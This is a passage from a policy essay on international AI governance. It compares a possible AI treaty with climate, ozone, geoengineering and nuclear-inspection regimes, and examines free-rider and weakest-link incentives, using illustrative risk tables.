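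The G20 is a sensible place to try. It includes the United States, China and the EU, and so nearly all the leading developers, although Taiwan isn't a member. Getting them to agree will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, describes American reservations and Chinese ambitions. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by researchers at Chinese institutions, would put the UN at the centre, but the United States has just voted against the UN's AI panel.

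Burnham's example is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to tighten financial regulation, but Brown was acting after the 2008 crash. Chatham House (2026) finds that lasting international rules seldom come from foresight alone, and cites Chernobyl and the financial crisis as disasters that produced them. The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Governments signed it before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, though the hole's discovery two years earlier had caused widespread alarm.

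On its website, Chatham House advises preparing what it calls "off-the-shelf" arrangements, so that governments don't have to negotiate from nothing in a crisis. The Manchester Compact's standards could serve this purpose even if the compact fails in 2027. The approach depends on a crisis that is severe enough to change minds but still survivable.

### When one careless actor is enough

All these proposals assume that an AI treaty is useful even if some countries stay out. That is true for climate. Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine, and cutting carbon depends on the sum of those efforts. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. Deflecting an asteroid takes only the single best effort.

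AI safety includes all three. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to control AI systems and publishes it, everybody can use it, so research depends mostly on the best effort. Whether everybody does use it is a different matter. Suppose ten countries emit 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide each and agree to halve that. Suppose also that ten developers agree to take precautions that would make their models completely safe. The results depend on how the AI risks are related:

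| | Nobody complies | Nine of ten comply | All ten comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 40 billion tonnes | 22 billion tonnes | 20 billion tonnes |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe, if each careless developer adds a separate 1 percent risk | 9.6% | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe, if all careless developers share one 10 percent risk | 10% | 10% | 0% |

One defector reduces the climate treaty's benefit by a tenth. The result for AI in the second row is almost the same. Each developer might have an accident of its own, so nine careful developers out of ten remove about nine-tenths of the danger.

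The third row describes a flaw in the technology itself. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that today's methods always produce an uncontrollable system once it becomes powerful enough. If they do, any careless developer will cause the disaster, whether there are ten or one. Nine countries could then pay for all the precautions and gain only some extra time. Misuse of a downloadable model can work like this too, because criminals need only one developer to release it.

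Nobody knows whether AI risk is closer to ordinary accidents or to a shared flaw, and real risks are probably a mixture of both. The comparison with climate treaties holds for ordinary accidents but is misleading for a shared flaw, which a treaty like Paris, with wide membership and uneven effort, is much less suited to handle.

### Why agreement might be easier than for carbon

The same facts can also help negotiators. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover about 90 percent of that computing power. They account for a little under half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, and the rest comes from almost every other country.

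Smaller groups also negotiate faster. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. But the researchers warn that talks tend to go badly when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or know much more about the technology, and both are true of AI.

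A shared risk of extinction also changes what a country gains by cheating. If one of the ten countries in the carbon example refuses to halve its emissions, the extra 2 billion tonnes do $380 billion of harm at $190 a tonne. If the country bears a tenth of that harm, it loses $38 billion but avoids the cost of the cuts, which might be $100 billion. It therefore gains $62 billion by cheating, while everybody else bears the remaining $342 billion of harm.

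Suppose the United States is the last careless country in the table's third row. By refusing precautions, it exposes its own people to a 10 percent chance of extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, Americans' expected loss is $330 trillion, more than ten times the country's yearly output. No commercial gain could make up for that. A government that believed this would want to comply if it expected every other country to, since it would gain from complying, as the United States did from giving up CFCs. The difficulty would be trust, because a country that expects a rival to cheat gets no safety from its own restraint and may fall behind.

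The argument works only if the government believes the risk is high. If officials put it at 1 in a million, the expected loss falls to $3.3 billion, and a leading AI company can earn more than that in a few months. Science panels are therefore more important to an AI treaty than the IPCC was to Kyoto. Accepting a high estimate of AI risk would give a government a strong selfish reason to cooperate, whereas a government that accepts the climate science still has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others.

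Harvard International Review notes that the United States and China may be less willing to limit themselves on AI than on carbon, because each sees AI as a source of power over the other. Countries did not expect higher carbon emissions to help them win a war. Many Americans also fear that regulating AI would let Chinese companies take the lead.

### Geoengineering and nuclear inspection

Solar geoengineering, another part of climate policy, may be a closer match for AI than cutting emissions. It means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying sulphur particles high in the atmosphere. Some estimates put the cost at a few billion dollars a year, which dozens of countries could afford. Climate efforts usually struggle because too few countries act, but a single country could use geoengineering to change the climate for everyone. Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver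 problem, because whoever wants the most cooling sets the temperature for the whole world.

AI has the same problem if one developer can create the risk alone. Suppose nine countries would accept at most a 0.1 percent chance of extinction in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and a tenth country would accept 5 percent. If the tenth country goes ahead, everyone faces a 5 percent risk. The most reckless country therefore sets the level of risk for all the others, whereas the least willing country in a carbon treaty only weakens the result.

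Geoengineering illustrates this danger well but offers few rules to copy, because no binding treaty governs spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. When an American start-up released sulphur from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking, the Mexican government could only announce a ban afterwards. Geoengineering is also easier to undo than the release of an AI model, since the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while copies of a published model can last indefinitely.

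Nuclear inspection has a longer record. Under a treaty signed in 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Because this material can be measured, the inspectors can look for losses of a definite size, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which they treat as enough for a bomb.

The system has failed more than once. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency gained wider powers to look beyond declared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many experts feared in the 1960s.

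Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. A large training run is hard to hide, so inspectors could find the site and check what the chips were doing. But the finished model fits on a few hard drives. Palacio notes that AI is also more widespread than nuclear technology and more deeply built into ordinary business. Inspection could therefore help control who trains the largest models, but would do much less to stop finished ones from spreading.

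Inspecting big training runs also assumes that the danger comes from a few powerful systems. *Today's AI Threat*, a paper from CISAC, a Stanford University centre for security research, describes AI as less like a nuclear attack than a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably from one system to another. Its examples are disinformation and political polarisation, which come from products that millions of people already use. An inspector who counted chips could not measure those harms.
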